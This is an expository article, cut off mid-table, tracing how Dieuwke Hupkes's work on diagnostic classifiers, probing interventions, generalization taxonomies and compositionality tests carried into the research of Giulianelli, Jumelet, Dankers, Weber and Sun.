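# Dieuwke Hupkes's influence through students and collaborators in interpretability and generalization research

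## Who worked with Dieuwke Hupkes, and which research programmes did they share?

Dieuwke Hupkes is a computational linguist at Meta who studies language models, the neural networks that chatbots and translation systems use to process text. She researches what information a network holds in its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving an input and producing an output. She also researches generalization, meaning how well a model performs on inputs that differ in a specified way from its training data. She has worked on both topics with collaborators, first at the University of Amsterdam and then at Meta. Mario Giulianelli, Jaap Jumelet, Verna Dankers, Lucas Weber and Kaiser Sun each wrote at least one paper with her. How much she influenced their own research depends partly on her role, since a doctoral supervisor shapes a career differently from one co-author among twenty.

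After a bachelor's degree in physics and astrophysics, Hupkes took the Master of Logic at Amsterdam from 2011 to 2013 and did a PhD there from 2015 to 2020, according to the page *Dieuwke Hupkes* on the site of Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation. Willem Zuidema was her supervisor, according to her website. In her dissertation, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (2020), she examined whether a certain kind of neural network can process nested structure and, if so, how. She defended it on 17 June 2020, held a short postdoc at the Amsterdam unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and joined FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, in Paris on 7 December 2020. ELLIS's page *Dieuwke Hupkes* still listed Meta as her affiliation in August 2026.

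### Supervisors, co-authors and colleagues

Zuidema supervised Jumelet's doctorate and Raquel Fernández co-supervised it, according to the University of Amsterdam's defence notice for *Finding Structure in Language Models*. Hupkes was therefore not one of Jumelet's official supervisors. Both worked with Zuidema, however, and the three published a paper together in 2019, while Hupkes was still a doctoral student. It received an honourable mention at CoNLL, a conference on computational language learning.

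Giulianelli, now an associate professor at University College London, has a personal website that lists two papers co-written with Hupkes but does not describe Hupkes as a supervisor.

Dankers and Sun also worked on the later of those two papers, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), which sorted several hundred studies into a common scheme. Its table of author roles credits only Hupkes, of the 20 authors, with supervision. Supervision here means directing a project, which is real influence but much less than directing a thesis. Giulianelli shared in the design of the method, the analysis, the first draft and the project administration. Dankers worked on the concept, software, analysis and figures, and Sun only on data curation. Dankers and Sun both list FAIR as an affiliation, Dankers alongside the University of Edinburgh. That puts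 them in the same company laboratory as Hupkes, although the byline doesn't show who hosted or directed them there.

In that paper, Hupkes and colleagues thank Weber, who is not an author, for comments on a draft. Meta AI's page *Dieuwke Hupkes* lists the joint paper with Weber (January 2021) and the one with Sun (November 2023).

| Collaborator | Papers with Hupkes | Other documented tie or post |
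|---|---|---|
| Mario Giulianelli | Subject–verb agreement (2018); taxonomy of generalization research (2022, journal version 2023) | Associate professor at University College London (2026) |
| Jaap Jumelet | CoNLL paper with Zuidema (2019); language modelling as a multi-task problem (2021) | Amsterdam PhD under Zuidema and Fernández |
| Verna Dankers | Compositional generalization (2020); German plurals (2021); compositionality in translation (2022); taxonomy | FAIR and University of Edinburgh at the time of the taxonomy |
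| Lucas Weber | Language modelling as a multi-task problem (2021) | Commented on a draft of the taxonomy |
| Kaiser Sun | Taxonomy; agreement between compositionality benchmarks (2023) | FAIR at the time of the taxonomy |

Elia Bruni co-wrote the paper with Weber and Jumelet, as well as Dankers's 2020 and 2022 papers, so even the core work on generalization always involved more than Hupkes and one junior colleague.

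### Diagnostic classifiers and the arithmetic experiment

Hupkes's PhD project was titled "Building a neural parser" (a parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences). In an interview with the University of Amsterdam during her PhD, she said she had soon decided this was too ambitious while nobody understood what neural models were doing. She therefore worked on ways to understand them.

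The main shared programme used the diagnostic classifier, a small model that takes a network's activations as input and tries to predict a property the researcher suspects the network is tracking. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, tested it on a toy language of arithmetic, extending a 2016 workshop paper. The language's words are the whole numbers from −10 to 10, "plus", "minus" and the two brackets. A sentence is a fully bracketed sum such as (ten minus (five plus three)), and its meaning is the answer, here 2. Every phrase has one exact meaning, without the ambiguity and idiom of ordinary language, and a researcher can write down, symbol by symbol, what a given method of calculation would have to keep in memory.

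The most important networks for the method were gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU reads a sentence one symbol at a time, mixing each new input into a list of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden state after the last symbol determines the answer. Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 GRUs, each with a hidden state of only 15 numbers, on sums containing one, two, four, five or seven numerals. They then tested the networks on sums of up to nine numerals, including lengths not used in training. Most performed well, and their errors grew slowly as the sums got longer.

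That leaves open how they did it. The researchers wrote out two candidate procedures:

- In the *recursive* strategy, the network works out each bracket on its own. Whenever a new bracket opens, it sets the unfinished result aside in a stack, and it fetches that result back when the bracket closes.
- In the *cumulative* strategy, the network keeps one running total and adds or subtracts every number as soon as it appears. It needs no stored results, only a record of whether it is currently in adding or subtracting mode, and of the modes to return to when brackets close.

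Both give the right answer, so the final output cannot tell them apart. The values along the way can. Take (five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)):

| Point in the sentence | Recursive: value of the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| after "five" | 5 | 5 |
| after "two" | 2 | 3 |
| after "three" | −1 | 6 |
| after "seven" | 6 | −1 |
| end | −1 | −1 |

The cumulative column reaches 6 because a minus inside a minus turns into a plus: 5 − 2 + 3.

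Hupkes and colleagues first plotted the activations. Two of the 15 cells changed sharply whenever the mode switched between adding and subtracting, which was suggestive. But plots of single cells miss anything that the network spreads over several cells, and nobody can inspect thousands of them by eye. The researchers therefore used a diagnostic classifier. They ran the trained network over many sums, recorded its hidden state after every symbol, and calculated the value that each strategy would have in memory at that point. Then, for each strategy separately, they trained a classifier to predict the value from the hidden state. They kept the classifier linear, so its prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state plus a constant. A more powerful classifier might do the arithmetic itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

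The cumulative strategy fitted much better. Over 5,000 sums with nine numerals, the classifier's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running totals and at only 0.52 with the recursive values, where 1 is a perfect match. A classifier could also identify the adding or subtracting mode, with at least 0.98 accuracy for sums of up to five numerals and 0.93 for sums of nine.

However, the classifiers did poorly on sums whose brackets nest to the right, as in (a − (b − (c − d))). These should be easy for a cumulative calculator, because they never require it to go back to an earlier mode before the sum is over. The values read from the network also drifted at every symbol, whereas a calculator's total jumps and then stays constant. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network followed a rough and more gradual version of the cumulative strategy. This seems a fair description of their evidence,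 though that evidence comes from the single best GRU on a toy task.

Hupkes and colleagues took a classifier's high accuracy as a sign that the network computes the information in question. High accuracy shows only that a linear model can read the information from the network's activations, and the network may never use it to produce its answer. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Hupkes did this with Giulianelli and others in the 2018 study of subject–verb agreement.

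A classifier trained on activations is called a probe, and several groups besides the one in Amsterdam arrived at probes within a couple of years of one another. Arne Köhn published work of this kind in 2015, followed in 2016 by Xing Shi and colleagues and by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. Hupkes and colleagues pointed to the similar methods of Yossi Adi and colleagues, who analysed sentence representations through auxiliary prediction tasks, and of Lieke Gelderloos and Grzegorz Chrupała, who studied a network that learned language from images. The arithmetic study added a way to test a whole procedure step by step, whereas a simpler probe looks for one fixed property, such as the length of a sentence. The use of a probe is therefore not enough to show that a later paper derives from Hupkes's work.

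### A taxonomy of generalization research

By the time of the interview, Hupkes regarded the classifiers as part of an existing toolbox and had turned to how to make networks generalize in a more human-like way. Her reason was more scientific than practical. A network that does human tasks in a non-human way may still be a good product, but researchers can learn less about people from it. This interest led to "Compositionality Decomposed", which she wrote with Dankers and others in 2020. At Meta, it widened into GenBench, a project to make thorough generalization tests normal practice in natural language processing (NLP). According to ILLC's *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP*, Hupkes led the project and the taxonomy was its first result.

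For decades, researchers mostly tested generalization by splitting a dataset at random, training a model on one part and testing it on the other. Scores on such tests rose quickly. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they went from between 60 and 70 in 2018 to over 90 in less than a year. But models with excellent scores were found to rely on shortcuts. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, some could often guess the answer from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote the examples had left patterns in it that hinted at the answer. Many papers documented such failures, but they used different definitions of good generalization. Hupkes and colleagues proposed classifying generalization experiments along five axes.

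| Axis | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why test generalization? | Practical; cognitive (comparison with humans); intrinsic (has the model learned the task as intended?); fairness |
| Generalization type | Generalization to what? | Compositional; structural; across tasks; across languages; across domains; robustness |
| Shift type | How do the data differ? | Covariate; label; full; assumed; multiple |
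| Shift source | Where does the difference come from? | Naturally occurring; natural data split artificially; one part generated; everything generated |
| Shift locus | Between which stages does it fall? | Training and test; the same within fine-tuning; pretraining and training; pretraining and test; multiple |

The third axis is the mathematical one. If x is an input and y is the correct output, the probability of a particular pair is p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), the probability of the input times the probability of that output given the input. A distribution shift is any difference in p(x, y) between the training data and the test data, and it can arise in either factor. In a covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not, so the inputs look different but the task is the same. In a label shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct outputs change. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint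 in a software review but praise in a mascara review. In a full shift, both change. Studies are labelled "assumed" when the researchers take it for granted, without checking, that the test and training data differ.

The source of the shift matters because it determines how much the experimenter controls. Someone who compares newspaper text with text messages controls neither the data nor how it is split. Someone who puts all the long sentences of a natural corpus into the test set controls only the split. With fully generated data, such as an artificial language, the experimenter controls both, but the data is further from real use.

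MASSIVE, a dataset by FitzGerald and colleagues (2022), shows how the axes combine. It contains about a million examples in 51 languages for testing whether models understand what a user wants. In the usual set-up for such tests, a model learns first from a large body of general text (pretraining) and then from labelled examples of the task in one language (fine-tuning), and is then tested on the task in other languages. The generalization type is across languages. Hupkes and colleagues classify the source as naturally occurring. They classify the locus as multiple because one shift lies between pretraining and fine-tuning and another between fine-tuning and test, which by their rules makes the shift type multiple too. Practical seems the best label for the motivation, and it is the usual one for cross-lingual work.

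To survey existing work, Hupkes and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, for titles and abstracts containing a form of the word "generalize". They discarded papers that did not test generalization and labelled the rest, and a second annotator checked the first's labels. This left 449 papers with 619 experiments. When the journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the University of Amsterdam (2023) put the number of experiments at over 700.

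More than 30% of the mapped studies examined generalization across domains, while few examined structural generalization or generalization across languages. Only 3% were motivated by fairness. Most experiments looked at covariate shifts, and most at a single stage of training. The authors acknowledge that their search method may explain some of this imbalance, because papers on several languages often use the word "transfer" and so are missed by a search for "generalize".

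Two other findings depend less on the search terms. More than a fifth of the studies with a practical motive used artificially split or fully generated data, so it is doubtful how much they reveal about practice. Researchers who tested compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts, most often gave practical reasons, but Hupkes and colleagues knew of little evidence that compositional models do better on natural language. They also found hardly any studies that checked whether results on artificial data carry over to natural data.

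The other finding was that assumed shifts were becoming more common. The authors call this a movement in the wrong direction and trace it to the huge and often secret collections of text that models now learn from. People outside a company who cannot inspect its training data cannot establish that a test is new to the model. In a 2023 University of Bristol talk, *The (un?)importance of Generalisation in NLP*, Hupkes warned that such collections may contain large parts of the datasets researchers use for evaluation. This problem, called contamination, threatens the whole scheme, since an experimenter who cannot see the training data can only fill in the third axis by guessing.

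To address the rest, the authors offered an "evaluation card", a form on which researchers can mark where their experiments fall on each axis, but no standard tests. They also did not refute the objection that a model trained on enough English text may seldom meet anything truly unfamiliar in use, so that complex generalization would hardly matter in practice. They replied only that researchers who believe this of their own set-up should say so and explain why.

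Hupkes's two programmes barely overlap in the taxonomy, because the review covers experiments on what models do and leaves out probing papers, which examine what models' activations contain. Hupkes and colleagues saw no reason in principle why the five axes could not cover both, and suggested that a future study use the same labels to compare behavioural and representational experiments.

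## What became of diagnostic classifiers in the work of Giulianelli and Jumelet?

The arithmetic study did not test whether the network uses the information that a diagnostic classifier reads from it. *Under the Hood* (2018) tried to test this with real English instead of arithmetic. Giulianelli, Jack Harding and Florian Mohnert, then students in Amsterdam, wrote the paper with Hupkes and Zuidema.

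### Reading and changing grammatical number

An English present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number, as in "the dog chases" and "the dogs chase". In "the keys to the cabinet are", the singular noun "cabinet", called an attractor, stands between the plural subject and its verb. A model that goes by the nearest noun will choose "is". To get the verb right, a model has to work out the subject's number, remember it and ignore the attractor.

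The team studied a language model that Kristina Gulordava and colleagues had trained on English Wikipedia. It was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads one word at a time, with two layers of 650 units. Each layer has a hidden state, a memory cell that carries information from word to word, and three gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves the cell. Gulordava's test has 41 sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, made by substituting random words of the same grammatical kind so that the model can't rely on meaning. The model passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. It passed on 78.1% of the original sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

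Giulianelli and colleagues trained ten classifiers to predict whether the verb was singular or plural, one for each of the five kinds of activation in each of the model's two layers. They tested the classifiers separately on sentences the model got right and sentences it got wrong. The signal was clearest in the second layer, where the hidden-state classifier was right 90% of the time on sentences the model got right and 62% on sentences it got wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures for the first layer were 74% and 57%.

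They then borrowed a technique from neuroscience to test whether the network stored number the same way throughout a sentence. They trained a separate classifier for each position and tested each one at every position. Classifiers trained at the subject or the verb did poorly elsewhere, while those trained on the words in between worked well on one another's positions. They concluded that the network uses a short-lived "surface" code around the subject and a more lasting "deep" code for the words that follow. In sentences the model got wrong, accuracy was already lower at the subject, before any attractor had appeared, and it fell below chance after the attractor.

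So they intervened at the subject. They stopped the network there, took the hidden state and memory cell of both layers, and asked the classifiers for the verb's number. They compared the answer with the correct one and shifted the activations slightly to reduce the error. In symbols, if *a* stands for the activations and *E* for the classifier's error:

*a*′ = *a* − η · ∂*E*/∂*a*, with η = 0.5

If the classifier is logistic with weights *w*, assigns the plural a probability *p*, and is trained with cross-entropy error, the gradient is (*p* − *y*)*w*, where *y* is 1 for plural and 0 for singular. The step is then *a*′ = *a* + 0.5(*y* − *p*)*w*, which moves the activations along the classifier's weights, and further the more wrong the classifier was. After this single step, the network processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

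After the intervention, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. Predictions for other words hardly changed. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but the intervention made "suggests" clearly more probable. The effect also lasted through later words and spread to the gates, which the researchers had not altered.

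The first gain amounts to only three of the 41 original sentences. The gain on the nonsense set, about 18 of 369 sentences, is firmer evidence. The paper presents the intervention as a way to improve the model, but it works only if someone supplies the correct grammatical number for each sentence, and anyone who has that already knows which verb to choose. The intervention is therefore not a usable repair, though it is evidence that this information has a causal role. A comparison with an equally large change in a random direction would have made that evidence stronger, but the paper reports none.

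### Does the network use what a probe finds?

Critics of probing make two complaints. The first is that a probe may learn the task from its training examples instead of finding the answer in the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and training a probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and on this control task "selectivity".

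On parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A non-linear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The non-linear probe's high score on the real task is therefore weak evidence about the network. These figures support Hupkes's preference for linear classifiers. The control is hard to apply to the agreement study, though, because it suits properties of single words better than properties of whole sentences, as Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers*.

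The more serious complaint is that a network may hold information and never use it. Belinkov attributed this problem to training the probe after the network, which means the probe's score does not depend on the network's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so that tracking it could not help, and found that a probe could still learn to predict it. Using a linear probe or showing high selectivity does not resolve the problem. *Under the Hood* resolves it for one property in one network, by showing that changing the activations the classifier reads changes which verb the network gives a higher probability.

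Hupkes returned to the question with a different team. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, objected that interventions like the one from 2018 show that a network represents something but not where. Their method dispenses with the probe and searches directly for a few units that control the output. At the subject, it replaces the hidden state *h* with

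*ĥ* = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *h* + *m* ⊙ *b*

where *m* is a list of zeros and ones that selects units, *b* holds their new values, and ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit. Training looks for the *m* and *b* that make the model switch from the verb form it prefers to the other one. It also penalizes every additional unit and any change to the model's other predictions.

Changing an average of 5.7 of the 1,300 hidden units in Gulordava's LSTM reversed its choice of verb form in 91.5% of cases. In sentences such as "The ranger yelled because", changing an average of 5.3 units switched the next word between "he" and "she" in 93.9% of cases. When the team changed the units at every word instead of only at the subject, two units controlled verb number. Yair Lakretz, Hupkes and others had identified one of them in 2019 by switching units off one at a time. The method reversed 88.7% of choices on five newly trained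 copies of the network.

This is better evidence of control than the 2018 result, because it works in both directions and on far more sentences. However, the sentences came from templates with a small vocabulary. Most of the learned values also lie close to −1 or 1, the limits of a hidden unit's range, and the network may seldom reach such states by itself. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) lists two weaknesses of interventions that use probes, both identified in earlier work: an intervention meant to remove a property can leave traces that the model still uses, and it can damage related properties, which may then be the real cause of the change in the model's behavior.

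Giulianelli writes on his website that, according to "the very kind Aaron Mueller", the 2018 paper introduced the first causal interpretability method for language models. Mueller's own survey with Brinkmann and colleagues, *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2026), is more cautious. It places the paper among the "first hints" of the current wave of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain a model's behaviour through its internal parts. The survey's 2024 version has nearly the same wording, with "causal" in place of "mechanistic".

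The survey also describes similar work by Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, who forced units in word embeddings on or off in 2017, and by David Bau's group, who studied image generators. Mueller and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Jesse Vig and others with making such methods popular. None of this contradicts the claim on Giulianelli's website, since word embeddings and image generators are not language models in the usual sense. But that claim doesn't appear in the survey, and the published record supports only "one of the first".

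### Jumelet: from "any" to 101 languages

Jumelet recalls in the acknowledgements of his 2024 University of Amsterdam thesis that he asked to work with Hupkes after she discussed a paper on verb agreement in a course. Their first joint paper, in 2018, was about negative polarity items, words such as "any" and "ever" that need a negation or another expression to permit them. For example, "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is acceptable, but "Mary ate any cookies" is not. They found that an LSTM connects such words to the expressions that permit them. This paper and *Under the Hood* appeared at the first BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks for language. Hupkes and Giulianelli later helped organize the workshop series, and Jumelet co-edited its proceedings in 2023 and 2024.

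In 2019 Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes turned to contextual decomposition, which splits a prediction into the contributions of different parts of the input and of the model's built-in biases. According to the abstract on the ACL Anthology page *Jaap Jumelet*, they found that the model relied strongly on default reasoning to assign number and gender, assuming one value unless something in the sentence pointed to the other. A 2021 paper by Jumelet, Hupkes and two others extended the method to models with attention, the mechanism that lets a network draw directly on earlier words.

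Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) returned to the diagnostic classifier in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, to test whether LSTMs learn the general rule for where negative polarity items (NPIs) such as "any" can appear. "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies that she didn't eat chocolate cookies, but "Mary ate cookies" doesn't imply that she ate chocolate ones. Linguists call contexts of the first kind downward monotone, and these are roughly the contexts that allow "any". A linear classifier distinguished the two kinds with 97% accuracy from the LSTM's hidden state just before the NPI.

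To test whether the classifier had learned one shared property, Jumelet and colleagues trained it without each of nine types of context in turn and tested it on the missing type. Accuracy stayed above 90% for five types but fell to 66% for superlatives. They then compared the classifier with the model's output weights. An LSTM language model has one set of output weights for each word in its vocabulary, and a word becomes more probable the better the hidden state matches its weights. Jumelet and colleagues ranked all 50,000 words by how closely their weights pointed in the same direction as the classifier's, and eleven polarity items had a median rank of 9. The direction the classifier uses to identify "downward monotone" contexts is therefore close to the one that makes the model predict "any".

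The classifier might only have learned to detect that "any" was likely to come next, so the authors removed every sentence with a polarity item from the training text and trained new models. The classifier still reached 95%. They also trained models with polarity items removed from one type of context at a time. These models' preference for "any" in the right places fell by between 2 and 15 percentage points, so the models had generalized, though imperfectly. The authors also say the link to the output weights weakened only slightly, which seems an understatement, since the median rank for conditionals went from 1,121 to 6,634.

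Comparing weights ties a probe more closely to a model's predictions than accuracy alone can, but it is still weaker evidence than an intervention. The authors named newer probing methods, including Hewitt and Liang's, as a next step.

Jumelet's research moved away from diagnostic classifiers. None of the abstracts of his papers after 2021 on the *Jaap Jumelet* page mentions them. Filtered training remained part of his work. A 2024 paper made it a general method, removing many different constructions from the training text and comparing LSTMs with transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models. The transformers were better at predicting text, but the two did equally well on constructions missing from their training text.

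Only one of the thesis's seven research chapters, the one on monotonicity, comes from a paper with Hupkes. Two others are about priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has just encountered. Another two use artificial languages with known grammars, so that researchers can check an interpretation against the truth. The arithmetic study used the same approach, but the idea could have come from either Hupkes or Zuidema, since Zuidema co-wrote that study and both of Jumelet's papers on artificial languages.

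Since the thesis, Jumelet has mostly tested what models do with grammar in many languages. MultiBLiMP, published in 2026, has more than 128,000 pairs of sentences in 101 languages. Each pair differs only in whether the subject and verb agree, and a model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. MultiBLiMP applies the test from *Under the Hood* on a much larger scale, but the test originated with Tal Linzen and colleagues, whose work Hupkes had taught in that course. A Turkish counterpart covers 16 grammatical phenomena, and BabyBabelLM collects text in 45 languages that resembles what a child hears and reads.

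Zhanyu Chen and Jumelet used MultiBLiMP in 2026 to compare ways of measuring the same grammatical knowledge. They found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made models worse at grammar, especially in languages with little data. Models also retained some grammatical knowledge that did not appear in their answers to direct questions. This again concerns the difference between what a model contains and what it does, but Chen and Jumelet studied it using the model's probabilities, without training a probe.

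### Giulianelli's return to probes

Giulianelli came to focus mainly on the principles of information processing behind language use in people and machines. In 2026 he returned to probing with a project on whether AI agents pursue goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, credit him with conceiving and leading it. Behaviour alone is ambiguous, since an agent that takes a wrong turn may lack the goal or may only be mistaken about where it is. The team therefore tried to decode the agent's internal representation of its surroundings.

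The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. It received a square grid, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, written out as symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and itself, and chose one move at a time. The agent made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a grid contained a key that opened nothing, 75% of the agent's wrong moves went towards the key.

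Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before and just after its reasoning. They trained a probe to predict what a cell contained from these activations and the cell's coordinates. The predictions for every cell together form a map. A non-linear probe got up to 75.7% of cells right, on 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe got 39.1%. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

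The probe's design may explain part of that gap. A linear probe only adds up its inputs, so it can hardly use the activations to determine which coordinates contain a wall. The non-linear probe is a type that did badly on selectivity. The map was also coarse, because the probe tended to mark several neighbouring cells as the goal, though its best guess was on average less than two steps from the real one.

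After the model had reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The paper suggests that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the layout of the grid towards representing its next move.

They then judged the agent's moves against the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on that map, and 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They take this to mean that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. But slightly more moves, about 87%, were optimal on the real grid. And when a move looked wrong on the decoded map, it was right on the real grid in 61% to 87% of cases, depending on grid size, so the mistake was often in the map rather than in the agent. The decoded map fits the moves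 better when they allow up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but that also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

To test whether the model uses the map, the team ran it on pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer changed the move in none of 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only at the words describing the grid or directly before the answer. This is weak evidence that the model uses the map, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid.

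In 2018, a single small intervention had changed the outcome. The architecture probably explains much of the difference. An LSTM carries all its information about earlier words in its hidden states and memory cells, so after a change at the subject, the rest of the sentence has no other record of the subject's number. GPT-OSS-20B is a transformer, which can use its activations at earlier words at every layer, so a change in one place leaves the original information available in others. The tests also differed. *Under the Hood* could succeed by changing a prediction that was already close, as with "suggests", whereas the 2026 team had to reverse a move the agent was already getting right.

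Arghal and colleagues also did not repeat the 2018 procedure, since they copied activations instead of pushing them along a probe's gradient. It is uncertain whether such a push would have worked, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for the doubt. Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of two classes, say singular and plural. The weights of a standard linear probe are Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ describes how activations vary together within each class. Unless Σ has a special form, this direction differs from Δμ, so the best direction for telling two classes apart need not be the best one for turning one into the other. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical questions, a probe's confidence was practically uncorrelated with the effect of steering the model (r = −0.002).

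## How did research on generalization continue in the work of Dankers and Weber?

Verna Dankers and Lucas Weber worked with Hupkes on generalization. Dankers studied whether networks build the meaning of a sentence from its parts, and later what they memorize instead. Weber studied whether a model that learns one piece of grammar also gets better at related pieces.

### Five tests of compositionality

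According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of an expression follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" can therefore understand "brown cat" as well. Whether neural networks can work like this is an old dispute, and by 2019 there was experimental evidence on both sides. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, blamed part of the disagreement on the word itself, because researchers who tested for compositionality were testing different things. They separated five properties and designed a test for each:

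- *Systematicity*: can the model combine familiar parts that it has never seen together?
- *Productivity*: can it handle inputs longer than any it saw in training?
- *Substitutivity*: does its output stay the same when a synonym replaces a word?
- *Localism*: does it work out the small parts of an expression before the larger ones?
- *Overgeneralization*: during training, does it apply a rule even to the exceptions?

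They tried the tests on an artificial task called PCFG SET. The input is an instruction for editing strings of symbols, and the output is the edited string. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C. "Echo" doubles the last symbol and "remove_first" drops the first of two strings, so "echo remove_first D K, E F" gives E F F. The team generated about 100,000 examples and matched their length and depth of nesting to those of real English sentences. Like the arithmetic language, the task has no idioms or ambiguity that could explain a failure.

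The localism test shows how this works in practice. Take the input "echo append C, prepend B, A", where "append" puts the second string after the first and "prepend" puts it in front. The researchers ask the model for the answer to the whole input. Then they take the same model through the calculation piece by piece:

1. "prepend B, A" gives A B
2. "append C, A B" gives C A B
3. "echo C A B" gives C A B B

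At each step they insert the model's own previous answer, right or wrong. The model passes if its final answer matches the one it gave for the whole input. The test measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake both ways still passes.

The researchers compared an LSTM with attention, a convolutional network (which repeatedly combines small windows of neighbouring symbols) and a transformer. The scores are averages over three training runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

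| Test | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test examples | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Systematicity | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity, synonyms equally common | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Substitutivity, one synonym rare | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Localism | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralization (peak) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The transformer did best on everything except localism, where the convolutional network's reliance on local operations probably helped. But the transformer's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.72 on inputs containing pairs of functions that had not appeared together in training, and to 0.50 on inputs with at least nine functions after training on inputs with no more than eight. A high score on ordinary test examples is therefore weaker evidence of compositionality than one might expect, even on a task designed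 to require it.

The transformer's score of 0.90 with a rare synonym could come from an understanding of synonymy or from learning each word correctly on its own. Hupkes and colleagues therefore looked at the cases where the model got at least one of the two versions wrong, and there its answers matched only 34% of the time. The low localism scores also need careful interpretation, because the test partly measures how well a model handles long strings. Strings in the training data had at most five symbols, and working step by step often produces longer ones. A model might solve "reverse echo A B C D E" but fail on "reverse A B C D E E", which has the same answer. Hupkes and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had not learned the functions in a general form, which seems right.

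For the overgeneralization test, the team planted exceptions in the training data. "Reverse echo A B C" should give C C B A, but they changed the answer to A B C C. When such exceptions were rare, the transformer at one point in training gave the regular answer to 88% of them, even though the training data always gave the changed one. Later it memorized most of the exceptions. The LSTM often stopped following the rule without learning the exception. When the exceptions were ten times rarer, neither the transformer nor the LSTM learned them at all. A high peak in overgeneralization shows that a model has found the rule, but a good learner also has to learn when the rule doesn't apply.

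The authors did not tune the three architectures, and they warn against treating the scores as general judgments of them. The tests have stayed relevant longer than the scores. The paper won the 2025 IJCAI-JAIR Best Paper Prize, which goes to an article published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in the preceding five years, according to the journal. The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) lists it among the benchmarks for systematicity.

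### From artificial strings to Dutch translation

In arithmetic, (3 + 5) is 8 wherever it occurs. Natural language is only partly like this. "Raining cats and dogs" has nothing to do with animals, and in "She hated bananas and she liked dates" the meaning of "dates" depends on the first half of the sentence. A model that always translated piece by piece would get such sentences wrong. In *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) argued that tests on artificial data can't show whether a model knows when to translate piece by piece and when not to, so they adapted three of the five tests to machine translation.

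They trained transformers to translate English into Dutch on 69 million sentence pairs, on an eighth of those, and on about one million. Since a sentence can have several good translations, they again measured consistency, by changing one part of the input and checking whether the translation of the rest stayed the same. In one test they replaced a noun, and allowed one Dutch word and its article to change. In another they joined two sentences with "and", replaced the first, and compared the translations of the second. They also swapped British and American words, such as "doughnut" and "donut" or "aubergine" and "eggplant".

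| Change to the input | Test sentences | 1 million pairs | 8.6 million | 69 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New noun in the subject | Templates | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New noun in the subject | Real phrases in templates | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| New sentence before "and" | Templates | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| New sentence before "and" | Natural | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| British or American synonym | Templates | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
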